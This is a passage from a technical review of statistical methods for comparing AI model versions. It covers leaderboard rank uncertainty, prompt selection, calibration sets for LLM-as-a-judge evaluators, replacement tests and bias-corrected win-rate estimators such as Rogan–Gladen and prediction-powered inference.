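Even with equal treatment, ranks are much less certain than they look. In October 2026, the top model on Arena's mathematics leaderboard could plausibly have ranked anywhere from 1 to 29, according to Sargent and colleagues. Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a 95% interval of about 21 points either way, or a standard error of about 11. With that standard error, a developer who enters ten equally good versions and publishes only the best score would overstate the true score by about 17 points on average. The company would make the same mistake if it tested ten versions and reported the winner's score from that test.

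Huang and colleagues asked how few votes they would have to delete to change which model ranked first. They estimated how strongly each vote affects the gap between two models' scores, deleted the most influential votes, and refitted the scores.

| Leaderboard (human votes) | Votes | Deletions that change the leader | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
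| Webdev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

In the two Chatbot Arena votes, a top model lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Upsets like these have the most influence because the fit compares actual wins with expected ones. A model that loses to an equal falls half a win short of expectation, while one that loses to an opponent it was expected to beat 95% of the time falls 0.95 of a win short.

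Deleting two votes at random would almost never change the leader, so the result is less alarming than it sounds. It mainly shows that the top two models were nearly level. When two systems meet directly, erasing the leader's advantage requires deleting a share 2δ of the votes, or 10% at a win rate of 55%. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench is more robust because it uses expert annotators and carefully written questions. A wider gap between its top two models would have the same effect, and the deletion counts are consistent with both explanations. Rankings based on confidence intervals were also fragile, because a few votes can change any result close to a threshold. If B wins 480 of the company's original 900 votes, deleting two of those wins makes its lead statistically insignificant.

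### Choosing prompts whose outputs differ

Asking an annotator to compare two models' answers seems wasteful if the answers are almost the same. Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Which Prompts Make The Difference?*, tried to avoid prompts that produce such answers. They took 100 prompts from each of five datasets and used the probabilities that two models gave to their own words to measure how far apart the models' answers were. They put the prompts with the largest differences first, and annotators then chose the better answer or called a tie.

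For two sizes of the Flan-T5 model, the first 20% of prompts produced 54% fewer ties than a random selection. For two sizes of Dolly, they produced 22% fewer. The benefit was small across model families. Between Flan-T5 and Dolly, one measure of difference reduced ties by 10% and the other increased them slightly. The models are long out of date, but the pattern is plausible because closely related models more often give similar answers.

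If a fifth of comparisons end in ties, cutting ties by 54% raises the number of decisive votes per hundred only from 80 to 91. Boubdir and colleagues also report that the prioritised prompts put each pair of models in the same order as the full set of prompts early on. But the two Dolly models finished within 6 Elo points of each other, a win rate of about 51%, so matching their order is weak evidence for the method.

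The more serious problem is that selecting prompts changes what the study measures. Suppose versions A and B give clearly different answers to 20% of requests, and users prefer B's answer 75% of the time on those. On the rest, the answers are similar and users are evenly split. B's overall win rate is 0.2 × 75% + 0.8 × 50% = 55%. If the company uses only the requests with different answers, about 42 judgments are enough to detect B's lead, but the 75% describes preferences only on those requests. If B won only 42.5% of the remaining requests, the selected sample would still show 75% for B, even though A would win 51% of votes overall. Boubdir and colleagues acknowledge that their method may over-represent pronounced differences, and recommend it for setting priorities, not for excluding prompts.

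Weighting also fixes this if the company judges some requests of both kinds. It could collect 450 judgments on each kind and combine the two win rates with weights of 0.2 and 0.8. The estimate is again right on average, but it is less precise than one from 900 random requests, because half the judgments go to requests that make up only a fifth of the weight. The standard error rises from 1.7 to 1.9 percentage points, and the power falls from 85% to 74%.

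Selection does help when annotators mark similar outputs as ties instead of picking one at random. In the extreme case, the two versions give identical answers to the other 80% of requests. The company can find these automatically, count each as half a win without showing it to annotators, and use all 900 judgments on the rest. The standard error of the overall win rate then falls from about 0.7 percentage points to 0.3.

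### When the difference could be anywhere

Lee considers a more general version of the problem, in which requests fall into several kinds and the company doesn't know for which kinds users prefer one version. He proves that dividing the judgments among the kinds in proportion to their ordinary use gives the best possible guarantee, up to constant factors.

In the proof, the whole difference between the systems lies in the kind of request with the fewest judgments relative to its share. Suppose four kinds of request are equally common, and the company gives one of them 90 judgments and the others 270 each. If users have a preference only on the kind with 90, the study is no more informative than a proportional study with 360 judgments. Dividing the same 900 judgments equally, with 225 for each kind, avoids this problem.

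The theorem is better understood as a safeguard for a company that has no idea which kinds of prompt produce the difference. Lee presents it as a result about preferences spread thinly over many prompts, but if the margin is the same on every kind of prompt, any division of the budget works equally well.

The theorem also defines a difference in an unusual way, as the sum of the squared margins, wᵢδᵢ², where wᵢ is the share of requests of kind i and δᵢ is the margin on them. Squaring removes the sign, so if B wins 60% of writing requests and 40% of equally common coding requests, the total is the same as if B won 60% of everything, even though its average win rate is 50%. A test of the average would find no preference, while separate tests with 450 judgments on each kind would almost always find both. These preferences matter to the company if it can use B for writing and A for coding, but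 they cancel out if it must choose one version for all requests.

A simpler argument supports proportional allocation for estimating the average win rate. If votes on every kind of prompt are equally noisy, as they nearly are in close comparisons, the estimate is most precise when each kind's share of the judgments matches its weight in the average.

Lee allows one exception, when the differences are concentrated in a few kinds of request. The company then first collects a small number of judgments on every kind, keeps the 10% to 30% of kinds with the largest squared margins, and collects the remaining judgments on those. With ten kinds, his rule requires at least 23 judgments on each, or about a quarter of the 900 judgments. The margins would then have a standard error of about 10 points, which is far too large to detect a 5-point difference.

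The condition for using this method is also too easy to meet. It requires, for example, that the top fifth of kinds hold at least 30% of the estimated squared margins, but chance alone would usually give them more than half even if users had no preference on any kind. The final test then pools all the second-stage votes, so a strong preference for A on one chosen kind can cancel a strong preference for B on another.

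When Lee replayed the method on existing votes, it raised average power on MT-Bench from 6.7% to 8.1% across 15 pairs of models, but both figures are barely above the 5% false-positive rate. It didn't raise average power on Chatbot Arena, where he had to group the one-off prompts by features such as language. For a study of the average win rate, drawing requests at random from the assistant's log is simpler and needs no weights.

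## What a small calibration set reveals about an automatic evaluator

A language model can compare A's and B's outputs on every request in the assistant's log for a small fraction of what it would cost to have users do it. Before relying on this automatic evaluator, the company needs a calibration set, a sample of items that both people and the evaluator have judged. The human labels can serve four purposes, and a set large enough for one may be far too small for another.

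| Purpose | Question | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring | How often does the evaluator pick the output that people prefer? | Too few items, or unreliable labels |
| Choosing | Which of several evaluators or prompts is best? | The winner was partly lucky |
| Fitting | How should the company adjust or combine the evaluators' answers? | The adjustment reflects accidents of a small sample |
| Replacing | Does the evaluator agree with people about as well as another person would? | The test is too lenient |

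In annotation projects, "calibration" can also mean a training session in which annotators judge practice items and discuss their disagreements. This changes how the annotators answer but does not change the evaluator. Practice items don't belong in the calibration set, because annotators who have heard the agreed answer will tend to repeat it.

### Measuring accuracy

Suppose the company tests an evaluator on outputs from older versions of the assistant, which differed more than A and B do, and the evaluator picks the output that a user chose on 80% of the items. With n items, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / n).

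| Labelled items | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| 50 | 11 points |
| 100 | 8 points |
| 200 | 5.5 points |
| 400 | 4 points |

With 50 items, the interval runs from 69% to 91%. That is narrow enough to rule out guessing, but too wide to tell a mediocre evaluator from a very good one. The accuracy estimate also applies only to items like those in the sample, so the company can't assume the same accuracy for A and B, whose outputs are harder to tell apart.

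Annotators' mistakes usually make a good evaluator look worse. Suppose every item has a right answer, which the evaluator finds 90% of the time and a single annotator 85% of the time. If their errors are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.78

The majority of three such annotators is right 94% of the time, so the evaluator's measured accuracy rises to 85%. (For finding out which of two evaluators is better, single labels on more items remain the better buy, as Dorner and Hardt showed.)

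If the company knows the annotators' accuracy, q, it can reverse the calculation:

true accuracy = (measured accuracy − (1 − q)) / (2q − 1)

Here that gives (0.78 − 0.15) / 0.70 = 0.90. Dividing by 0.70 also widens the margin of error, from 5.7 to 8.2 points with 200 labels.

This correction depends heavily on the errors being independent. If confident-sounding answers mislead both the evaluator and the annotators, the evaluator's mistakes may all fall on items that the annotators also got wrong. The two would then agree on 95% of items, and the evaluator would look more accurate than it is. If the two never erred on the same item, they would agree on only 75%.

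### Items without a right answer

The correction also assumes that every item has a right answer, which is often false for preferences. Researchers can estimate q from how often two people agree. Two annotators who are each independently right 85% of the time agree on 74.5% of items. But two people also agree on 75% of items if users are unanimous on half and evenly split on the rest.

In that second case, no evaluator can match more than 75% of the votes on average. Taking the majority of three votes doesn't help, because the majority on the split items is also random. The correction would therefore give a flawless evaluator an accuracy of only 86%. Collecting ten votes on each of 50 items would show which case applies. About 20% of the items will get ten identical votes if annotators simply err 15% of the time, compared with about 50% if users are unanimous on half the items.

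Accuracy has a similar ceiling on the company's own requests. In the earlier example, 77% of users prefer B on half the requests and 33% do on the other half. An evaluator that always picks the more popular output matches a single user's vote 72% of the time and the majority of three votes 81% of the time. On these requests, 72% is therefore the highest accuracy to expect against single votes. It is also higher than the agreement between two users, which is only about 60%, so the evaluator predicts a user's vote better than another user's vote does.

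Any report of an evaluator's accuracy at predicting preferences should therefore include how often humans agree on the same items. When users split evenly on an item, the useful prediction is that about half will prefer each output, which an evaluator can express only as a probability.

### Choosing the best of many

Companies usually test several models, each with several prompts, and keep the combination that scores highest. Suppose 20 evaluators are all 75% accurate and make independent errors. On 50 items, the highest of their scores will average about 86%, and the extra 11 points are due to luck.

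The inflation shrinks with more items, to about 6 points with 200 and 4 with 400. It is also smaller when the evaluators make many of the same mistakes, as they probably would if they were one model with 20 different prompts. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the best of the 20 evaluators scores about 83% on 50 items.

The company can remove the inflation by choosing the winner on one set of items and measuring its accuracy on a separate set. This gives an unbiased score but doesn't improve the choice. If one of the 20 evaluators is 80% accurate and the other 19 are 75% accurate, the better one scores highest only about one time in six with 50 items, and about two times in three with 400.

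Comparing two evaluators on the same items is more efficient than testing them on separate samples, because the difference in their accuracy depends only on the items where they disagree. If they disagree on a fifth of the items and one is 5 percentage points more accurate, detecting the difference with 90% power takes about 830 items. Separate samples would need about 1,460 items each. With 100 labels, the company can reject bad evaluators, but it should choose among the good ones by cost or simplicity.

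### From picks to probabilities

An evaluator can be accurate and still give misleading probabilities. Its probabilities are calibrated if, among the items where it gives one output a 90% chance of being preferred, people prefer that output 90% of the time.

The Brier score measures both qualities together, as the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the vote, coded as 1 or 0. Lower is better. On the company's requests, an evaluator that correctly predicts probabilities of 77% and 33% has a Brier score of 0.20. One that makes the same picks with complete certainty scores 0.28. Predicting 55% for every request scores 0.25, so the overconfident evaluator scores worse than this constant prediction, even though its picks are the best possible.

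Human labels can correct overconfidence. A common method, Platt scaling, fits two numbers, a and b:

ln(p′ / (1 − p′)) = a × ln(p / (1 − p)) + b

Here p is the evaluator's original probability and p′ the adjusted one. Suppose the evaluator is right 70% of the time when it gives a probability of 90%. Setting a = 0.39 and b = 0 turns 90% into 70% and 60% into 54%. The adjusted probabilities better match how often the evaluator is right, but its picks and accuracy don't change because every probability above one half stays above it.

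Checking an evaluator's calibration takes more labels than checking its accuracy. Suppose an evaluator gives a 90% probability on 40 of 200 items and is right on 32 of them. Its accuracy on those 40 items is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from 68% to 92%. Because that interval includes 90%, we can't tell whether the evaluator is overconfident, even though 200 labels are enough to measure its overall accuracy fairly well.

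### Combining several evaluators

The company could also combine all its evaluators. It could give each one a weight, add up the weighted votes and turn the total into a probability. With seven evaluators, this takes about eight fitted numbers. Or it could use a joint table, which has a separate probability for every combination of answers. If seven evaluators can each answer A, B or tie, the table covers 2,187 combinations.

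Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, worked out when a small set of labels can support such a table. Their table estimates the probability of B for each combination of answers as

(number of labels for B + 0.5 × overall share of B) / (number of labels + 0.5)

When the overall share of B is one half, the table gives B a 90% chance for a combination that has occurred only twice, both times with a label for B. For a combination that has never occurred, the table uses the overall share.

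Zhu and colleagues divide the labels into three parts. They use the first to order the evaluators, usually from most to least informative. They use the second to fit the weights or the table for the first evaluator, the first two, and so on up to all seven. They use the third, the validation set, to pick the best of these candidates. They suggest a ratio of 1:2:1, which would split 400 labels into 100, 200 and 100. A company that also wants to report how well the chosen combination works needs a fourth part, because the validation labels were already used to choose it.

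The exact ratio used to divide the labels has little effect on the error. When the researchers divided fixed totals of 500 to 1,400 labels in four ways, the error changed by at most 0.002 on any dataset.

The comparison between the simple methods and the joint table covered four datasets, with 20 to 800 labels for fitting. The simple methods had lower error in 16 of 20 cases, and in 11 of those the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero. The intervals are probably too narrow, because they come from 30 random splits of the same items. The simple methods' advantage was clearest on LLMBar and RewardBench, where each pair has a designated better output. On Arena votes, the only one of the four datasets that records ordinary users' preferences, the joint table had slightly lower error at three of four sizes, and no difference was significant.

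A joint table can outperform weights when the evaluators' answers interact, for instance when one evaluator's vote is informative only if another has called a tie. Zhu and colleagues tested an extreme case with artificial data, in which the right answer depended on whether an odd or even number of six evaluators voted for B. No single vote carries any information in such data, so weights are useless. The table's error fell from 0.224 with 16 labels to 0.061 with 512, by which point the labels covered every combination that came up in testing. The four real datasets showed no sign of useful interactions, and adding a term for every pair of evaluators didn't lower the error on any of them.

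### Keep every evaluator, or only the best?

*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) argues against discarding weak evaluators. If the company knew exactly how reliable each evaluator was, an extra vote could never make the best combined prediction worse, because the rule for combining votes could ignore it. An evaluator that is right 30% of the time would be as useful as one that is right 70% of the time, because the company could reverse its votes.

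With few labels, though, the company doesn't know which votes to reverse. If an evaluator with a true accuracy of 45% is tested on 50 items, it will be right on more than half of them about one time in five.

Li tested the idea on four benchmarks with designated right answers and panels of 38 to 174 evaluators. After fitting, the full panel gave better probabilities than the three, five or ten most accurate evaluators in 11 of 12 comparisons. Li also reports that the fitted probabilities improve sharply at around 30 labels.

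These gains and label counts are hard to trust. On JudgeBench, one of the benchmarks, a plain majority vote picks the right output 70% of the time. After a fit that only rescales the majority's share of the vote, the reported accuracy is 100%. Rescaling one number can't correct that many mistakes if the right answer is sometimes the first output and sometimes the second. The most likely explanation is that almost every item in the data has the same answer code, so 30 labels were enough to fit a curve that gives that answer whatever the votes are.

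The results from before the fit, which don't have this problem, favour selection. Li's weighted vote of all 38 evaluators was right on 73.9% of JudgeBench items, compared with 80.3% for the top three alone. The weights treat the evaluators' errors as independent, so many related models that make the same mistake can outvote a few better ones.

The experiments by Zhu and colleagues give a sounder reason to keep weak evaluators, at least in a small panel. With simple methods, keeping all seven evaluators worked as well as, or slightly better than, using the validation labels to decide how many to keep on all four datasets. With a joint table, dropping evaluators helped every time. On Arena votes, for example, it lowered the error from 0.245 to 0.233.

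The two papers therefore agree where their methods are alike. An extra evaluator adds one weight to a simple method, which a few hundred labels can usually support, but can triple the number of combinations in a table. With dozens of closely related evaluators, the company should compare the full panel with the best few on separate items before deciding. It should also check whether it needs a panel at all, since on Arena votes the best single evaluator had an error of 0.234, compared with 0.232 for seven evaluators with simple weights.

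### What more labels buy

In the same experiments, the simple methods improve as the fitting set grows. The table gives the Brier scores. Predicting 50% for every item would score 0.25.

| Labels for fitting | RewardBench | LLMBar | Arena votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.022 | 0.211 | 0.237 |
| 100 | 0.022 | 0.197 | 0.235 |
| 200 | 0.022 | 0.191 | 0.233 |
| 300 (LLMBar) or 400 | 0.022 | 0.183 | 0.232 |

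On RewardBench, the evaluators are so accurate that 50 labels are enough. On LLMBar, some evaluators are much better than others, and each increase in labels helps the method identify the better ones. On Arena votes, using eight times as many labels brings almost no improvement. Some of the remaining error there comes from disagreement between voters, which fitting cannot remove.

These label counts leave out the 200 to 600 further labels used to order the evaluators and choose among candidates. They also count each pair of outputs twice, once in each order, so 100 labels represent about 50 different pairs.

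Very small calibration sets can do harm. In another test, Zhu and colleagues used only 16 or 64 labels in total and compared a fixed default method with one chosen by cross-validation, which repeatedly fits on part of the labels and tests on the rest. The cross-validated choice had a higher error than the default in seven of the eight reported results, though one of those differences was negligible. With 16 labels, both approaches had a higher error on Arena votes (0.267) than predicting 50% every time (0.25).

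A company can instead put a few labelled examples into the evaluator's prompt. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, tried this with four examples. The examples helped a lot when models scored summaries from 1 to 5. GPT-4o-mini's correlation with human scores, for example, rose from 0.49 to 0.60. When models compared two chatbot conversations from MT-Bench, accuracy changed by only −3 to +1 points. The models were from 2024, so newer ones may not show the same contrast. A plausible reason for it is that examples show a model how people use a scale, and a pairwise comparison has no scale to learn.

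Omar and colleagues found no general benefit from examples with newer models either. They tested whether models could replace an annotator across 20 datasets, and the models passed in 37.3% of cases without examples and 35.3% with them. Automatically rewriting the prompt didn't help the open models the researchers tried it on.

### Can the evaluator replace a person?

Accuracy alone can't settle whether an evaluator is good enough to replace an annotator, because annotators don't match the majority every time either. The alternative annotator test by Calderon and colleagues compares the evaluator with each person in turn. It needs at least three annotators who judge the same items, and works as follows:

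1. Leave out one annotator.
2. On each item, check whether the evaluator or the person left out agrees better with the remaining annotators.
3. Test whether the evaluator does at least as well as that person, after allowing for a margin.
4. Repeat for every annotator, with a correction for the number of tests. The evaluator passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

The margin accounts for a model being cheaper than a person. Calderon and colleagues recommend 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts.

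The choice of margin can decide the result. Suppose that, on 100 items, the evaluator agrees with the other annotators better than the left-out annotator does on 18, worse on 22, and equally well on 60. The evaluator is then behind by 0.04, with a standard error of 0.063. It fails with a margin of 0.1, because it is only about one standard error inside the limit, but passes with a margin of 0.2, where it is 2.5 standard errors inside.

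The larger margin for experts is debatable. The researchers justify it by experts' cost and reliability, but it makes the test most lenient where an evaluator's mistakes may matter most. With enough items, an evaluator could pass against experts even if it were worse than them on 25% of items and better on only 10%.

On nine of ten datasets, at least one of the models passed with some form of prompting. The exception was MT-Bench, the only dataset of pairwise preferences, but failing there doesn't show that the models were worse than the experts. GPT-4o matched the majority on 68% of items, and the experts agreed with each other on 66%. Most items had only two experts, so after leaving one out, the test usually compared the evaluator with a single vote.

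AltRA-Test, the replacement test by Omar and colleagues mentioned earlier, doesn't need the same people to judge every item, which makes it suitable for crowdsourced studies. It needs at least three human votes per item. The program draws a random sample of the items, with repeats allowed, and three votes for each. It then replaces one of the three votes with the evaluator's and calculates Krippendorff's alpha before and after. The evaluator passes if, in at least 95% of many such draws, alpha falls by less than the margin:

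margin = 0.1 × (1 − human alpha)

The company's users have an alpha of 0.20, so the margin is 0.08. Three votes form three pairs, two of which include the evaluator's vote. If the evaluator answers at random, those two pairs show no agreement beyond chance, and alpha falls by two-thirds, from 0.20 to 0.07. This drop of 0.13 exceeds the margin, so the random evaluator fails. At a human alpha of 0.10, it could pass, because the drop would be 0.07 and the margin 0.09. The researchers therefore require a human alpha of at least 0.2.

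Even at a human alpha of 0.20, the standard is low. By the same arithmetic, with enough items, an evaluator can pass if its alpha with people is just above 0.08, less than half the alpha among people. At a human alpha of 0.60, the evaluator needs about 0.54.

### Pass rates and the 100-item rule

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on up to 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With their standard prompt, which asks for step-by-step reasoning, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%). When the researchers counted the best of up to five prompting methods for each combination, the number rose to 95 (47%). No single method passed in more than 41% of the combinations. Part of the higher figure may be luck, because the researchers used the same 300 items to find the best prompt and to decide whether it passed.

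Whether a model passed depended more on the task than on the model. Every model passed on restaurant reviews, and none passed on four other datasets. On MultiPref, which contains preferences between chatbot answers, replacing one human vote with Gemini 3.1 Pro's raised alpha from 0.28 to 0.33, so the model agreed with people more than people agreed with each other. Most of the other preference datasets had a human alpha below 0.2, so passing on them means little.

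The image classification task had known answers to check against. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, while none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

Both papers conclude that about 100 items are often enough. Calderon and colleagues recommend 50 to 100, although evaluators usually needed 100 to 150 with the stricter margin of 0.1. For AltRA-Test, the typical minimum was 111 items, but Omar and colleagues calculated this only for models that passed with 300, so it doesn't measure how likely a good evaluator is to pass with 100. In their simulations, evaluators that were more accurate than the simulated people passed 88% of the time with 100 items and 98% of the time with 200. Evaluators that were less accurate than the simulated people passed less than 5% of the time with 100 items.

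The simulated tasks had four possible answers and six human votes per item. Omar and colleagues found that tasks with fewer votes or only two possible answers need more items, and a preference study that doesn't allow ties has only two. The company should therefore plan for about 200 items with three votes each, or 600 judgments. An evaluator that fails on a smaller calibration set may still be good enough.

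An evaluator can pass for users as a whole and still fail for some of them. On a dataset of chatbot safety ratings, four models passed when the test drew votes from all annotators. Only Gemma 3 12B also passed in each of 13 demographic groups, while the other three failed among Latinx annotators. With 13 tests, a good evaluator can easily fail one by chance, but three models failing in the same group suggests a real gap.

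An evaluator can also pass the test and still give the wrong win rate. Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal evaluator under their test always gives the majority's answer. On the company's requests, that evaluator would pass with the highest possible score but, like a count of majority votes, would put B's win rate at 50% instead of 55%.

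## Estimating win rates from an automatic evaluator and a few human labels

If an evaluator estimates B's win rate at 50% when the true rate is 55%, having it judge more requests will not correct the error. Human labels on some of the requests can correct it, and combining those labels with the evaluator's judgments sometimes gives a more precise estimate than the labels alone.

### Why the raw win rate is biased

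Two numbers describe an evaluator's errors. Its sensitivity, q₁, is the probability that it picks B when the user prefers B. Its specificity, q₀, is the probability that it picks A when the user prefers A. If p is B's true win rate, the evaluator's raw win rate, e, combines its correct and mistaken picks of B:

e = q₁p + (1 − q₀)(1 − p)

An evaluator that is right 80% of the time, whichever version is better, turns a true win rate of 55% into a raw win rate of 0.55 × 0.80 + 0.45 × 0.20 = 53%. An evaluator with 75% sensitivity and 85% specificity is also right about 80% of the time overall, but it gives a raw win rate of 48%, which puts the wrong version ahead.

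The raw rate is correct only when the two kinds of mistake cancel out. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an evaluator with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, whose mistakes cancel out when the true rate is 75%. The raw rate is too high when the true rate is below 75% and too low when it is above.

Adding items shrinks the standard error but does not reduce the bias, so false findings become more likely. If users are evenly split, an evaluator with the 75% sensitivity and 85% specificity above will pick B 45% of the time. The company would then declare a difference in about 85% of studies with 900 requests and in almost all studies with 10,000.

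High agreement with people does little to prevent false positives. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated significance tests on raw evaluator scores and found that, for many measures of agreement on numeric scores, the risk of a false positive is highest when agreement is almost perfect. This is plausibly because even a small constant bias becomes statistically significant when the evaluator has little random error.

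### Undoing the errors

If the company knows q₁ and q₀, it can solve the equation for p:

p = (e + q₀ − 1) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. In the symmetric example, it gives (0.53 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.60 = 0.55. The denominator, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect evaluator and 0 for one that chooses at random.

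In practice, the company estimates q₁ and q₀ from a calibration set with m₁ votes for B and m₀ votes for A. If the evaluator also judges n other items, the variance of the corrected win rate is approximately

[e(1 − e)/n + (1 − p)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + p²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / J²

Only the first term vanishes as n grows, and dividing by J² inflates the other two. With a true win rate near one half, 200 human labels and unlimited evaluator labels, an evaluator that is right 80% of the time gives a standard error of 0.047. The same 200 human labels alone would give 0.035, so the company would get a more precise estimate without paying for the evaluator.

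### Correcting the average instead

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) takes the evaluator's win rate on the unlabelled items and adds the average difference between the human votes and the evaluator's picks on the labelled ones, so it doesn't need the evaluator's error rates. Suppose the evaluator picks B on 53% of unlabelled requests. On the 200 labelled requests, users prefer B 112 times (56%) and the evaluator picks B 108 times (54%). PPI adds this 2-point difference to the 53%, giving an estimated win rate of 55% for B.

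If the labelled items are a random sample, this is right on average however bad the evaluator is. But a bad evaluator adds noise, so a tuned version, often called PPI++, gives it a weight, λ:

human win rate on labelled items + λ × (evaluator's rate on unlabelled items − its rate on labelled items)

Here, the evaluator shows whether the labelled sample happened to favour one version. In the example, it picked B on 54% of the labelled requests and 53% of the others, so the sample probably favoured B a little. With λ = 0.6, the estimate is 56% + 0.6 × (53% − 54%) = 55.4%. Setting λ to 0 ignores the evaluator, and setting it to 1 gives plain PPI.

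With unlimited evaluator labels, what remains is the variance of the human vote minus λ times the evaluator's pick. It is smallest when λ equals the covariance of the two divided by the variance of the pick, and the estimate then has variance

p(1 − p)(1 − r²)/m

where r is the correlation between pick and vote, and m is the number of human labels. An evaluator that is right 80% of the time has r = 0.6 near an even split, so the standard error is 0.028. The 200 labels are then worth 200 / 0.64, or about 312.

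The next table shows what 200 human labels are worth when combined with evaluators of different accuracy. It assumes that each evaluator is equally accurate whichever output people prefer, that the win rate is near one half, and that evaluator labels are unlimited.

| Evaluator's accuracy | Rogan–Gladen | PPI | Tuned PPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 38 | 167 | 238 |
| 80% | 112 | 250 | 312 |
| 85% | 192 | 333 | 392 |
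| 90% | 356 | 500 | 556 |
| 95% | 853 | 1,000 | 1,053 |

In every row, the tuned figure is the Rogan–Gladen figure plus 200. The Rogan–Gladen method uses the labels only to estimate the evaluator's error rates, and doesn't use the share of labelled users who preferred B. The tuned method in effect averages that share with the Rogan–Gladen estimate, weighting each by its precision.

Chen, Lu and colleagues proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) that plain PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples unless the evaluator is perfect. They also proved that no standard method improves on tuned PPI for yes-or-no labels. Both results assume that the labelled items are a random sample of the items under study.

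"Unlimited" need not mean very many. With 2,000 unlabelled requests, the 200 labels are worth 297 instead of 312.

The company can get the same precision without a correction formula. It runs the evaluator first, then draws the human sample so that the evaluator's picks of A and B appear in the same proportions as in the whole log. The plain human win rate in that sample has a standard error of 0.028, the same as the tuned estimate's. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) recommends starting this way, using automatic scores to organise a simple human sample, and adding further correction only if it improves the result enough to be worthwhile.

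### Tests on simulated and real votes

Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen despite its larger variance because it can remain valid when the calibration set differs in certain ways from the items under study. They simulated an evaluator with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity at 21 true rates from 0 to 1, using 1,000 test items and 200 calibration labels, and repeated each case 10,000 times. Intervals around the raw rate almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time at all 21.

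They then estimated the win rates of six models on Chatbot Arena, using GPT-4.1-mini as the evaluator and a tenth of the human votes for calibration. Over 100 random splits, the corrected 95% intervals contained the true rate 95% to 99% of the time. But they were 0.18 to 0.27 wide, or about 9 to 13 percentage points on either side of the estimate, so the company could not detect a 5-point lead with intervals like these.

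Chen and colleagues compared the methods on newer Arena votes, for Claude Opus 4 against each of three rivals. They used a tenth of the votes, 41 to 49 per pair, as labels. The 90% intervals had these average lengths:

| Method | Length of 90% interval |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.76–0.96 |
| PPI | 0.35–0.44 |
| Tuned PPI | 0.27–0.30 |

An interval 0.96 long covers nearly every possible win rate. The tuned intervals are shorter, but a standard 90% interval from 41 to 49 human votes alone would be about 0.24 to 0.26 long, so the evaluators, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, brought no visible gain. Their J was only 0.14 to 0.46, and even in theory an evaluator in that range adds at most about as much information as a quarter more human labels would.

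### When the correction beats human labels alone

In the table above, Rogan–Gladen catches up with 200 plain human labels at an accuracy just over 85%. The exact threshold follows from setting its variance equal to that of human votes. With accuracy q in both directions and a win rate of one half, this gives

q(1 − q) / (2q − 1)² = ¼

and q = 0.854. At that point r² is ½, so the tuned estimate is worth exactly twice the human labels.

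Lee and colleagues tested seven evaluators against this boundary, using Arena comparisons between Alpaca-13B and other models. None was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat human votes alone, though stronger evaluators such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, an instruction-following benchmark, even GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. The Arena result counts against Rogan–Gladen but not against using evaluators, because the tuned method benefits from any evaluator whose picks correlate with the votes, provided there are enough labels to estimate the weight.

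In the same paper, Lee and colleagues write that about 200 calibration labels give an interval shorter than 0.1 for the evaluator with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. This figure is easy to misread because it comes from an example with a raw rate of 30%. The corrected rate is then zero, and the lower half of the interval disappears because a win rate can't be negative. Even so, their formula gives a length of about 0.13. When the win rate is near one half, the same evaluator needs about 640 labels, split equally between votes for A and votes for B, to reach a length of 0.1. Using human labels alone takes about 384, and the tuned method takes about 240.

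Lee and colleagues can shorten the intervals by choosing how many calibration labels of each kind to use. Their rule is

m₀ ≈ (1/e − 1) × √((1 − q₀)/(1 − q₁)) × m₁

so the kind of vote on which the evaluator errs more gets more labels. They estimate the error rates from a pilot with, for example, ten labels of each kind. The rule helps most when one system rarely wins. At a true rate of 10%, it cuts the labels needed by about a third, but near one half it saves only 2% or 3%. It is also awkward for preferences, because the company can't know whether a user will prefer A or B until it has paid for the vote.

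### Labels from other systems

The company already has labels on older versions of the assistant and would like to reuse them for A and B. Rogan–Gladen requires the evaluator's sensitivity and specificity to be the same for the new versions as for the old ones. PPI requires the average difference between human votes and evaluator picks to be the same, but this difference usually changes with the win rate, even if the evaluator's error rates don't.

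Suppose that in the old labels users preferred the newer version 70% of the time, and the evaluator was right 80% of the time in both directions, so it picked the newer version on 62% of the old items, 8 points too few. In the first column below, the evaluator is as accurate at comparing A and B as it was on the old items. In the second, it always picks the more popular output on the company's requests, where users disagree more, which gives it a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 74%. B's true win rate is 55% in both columns.

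| Estimate of B's win rate | Same accuracy | Lower accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Raw evaluator | 53% | 50% |
| Rogan–Gladen, old labels | 55% | 50% |
| PPI, old labels | 61% | 58% |
| Either method, new labels on A and B (on average) | 55% | 55% |

The tuned version does worse than plain PPI with old labels (65% and 64%), because it starts from the old human win rate.

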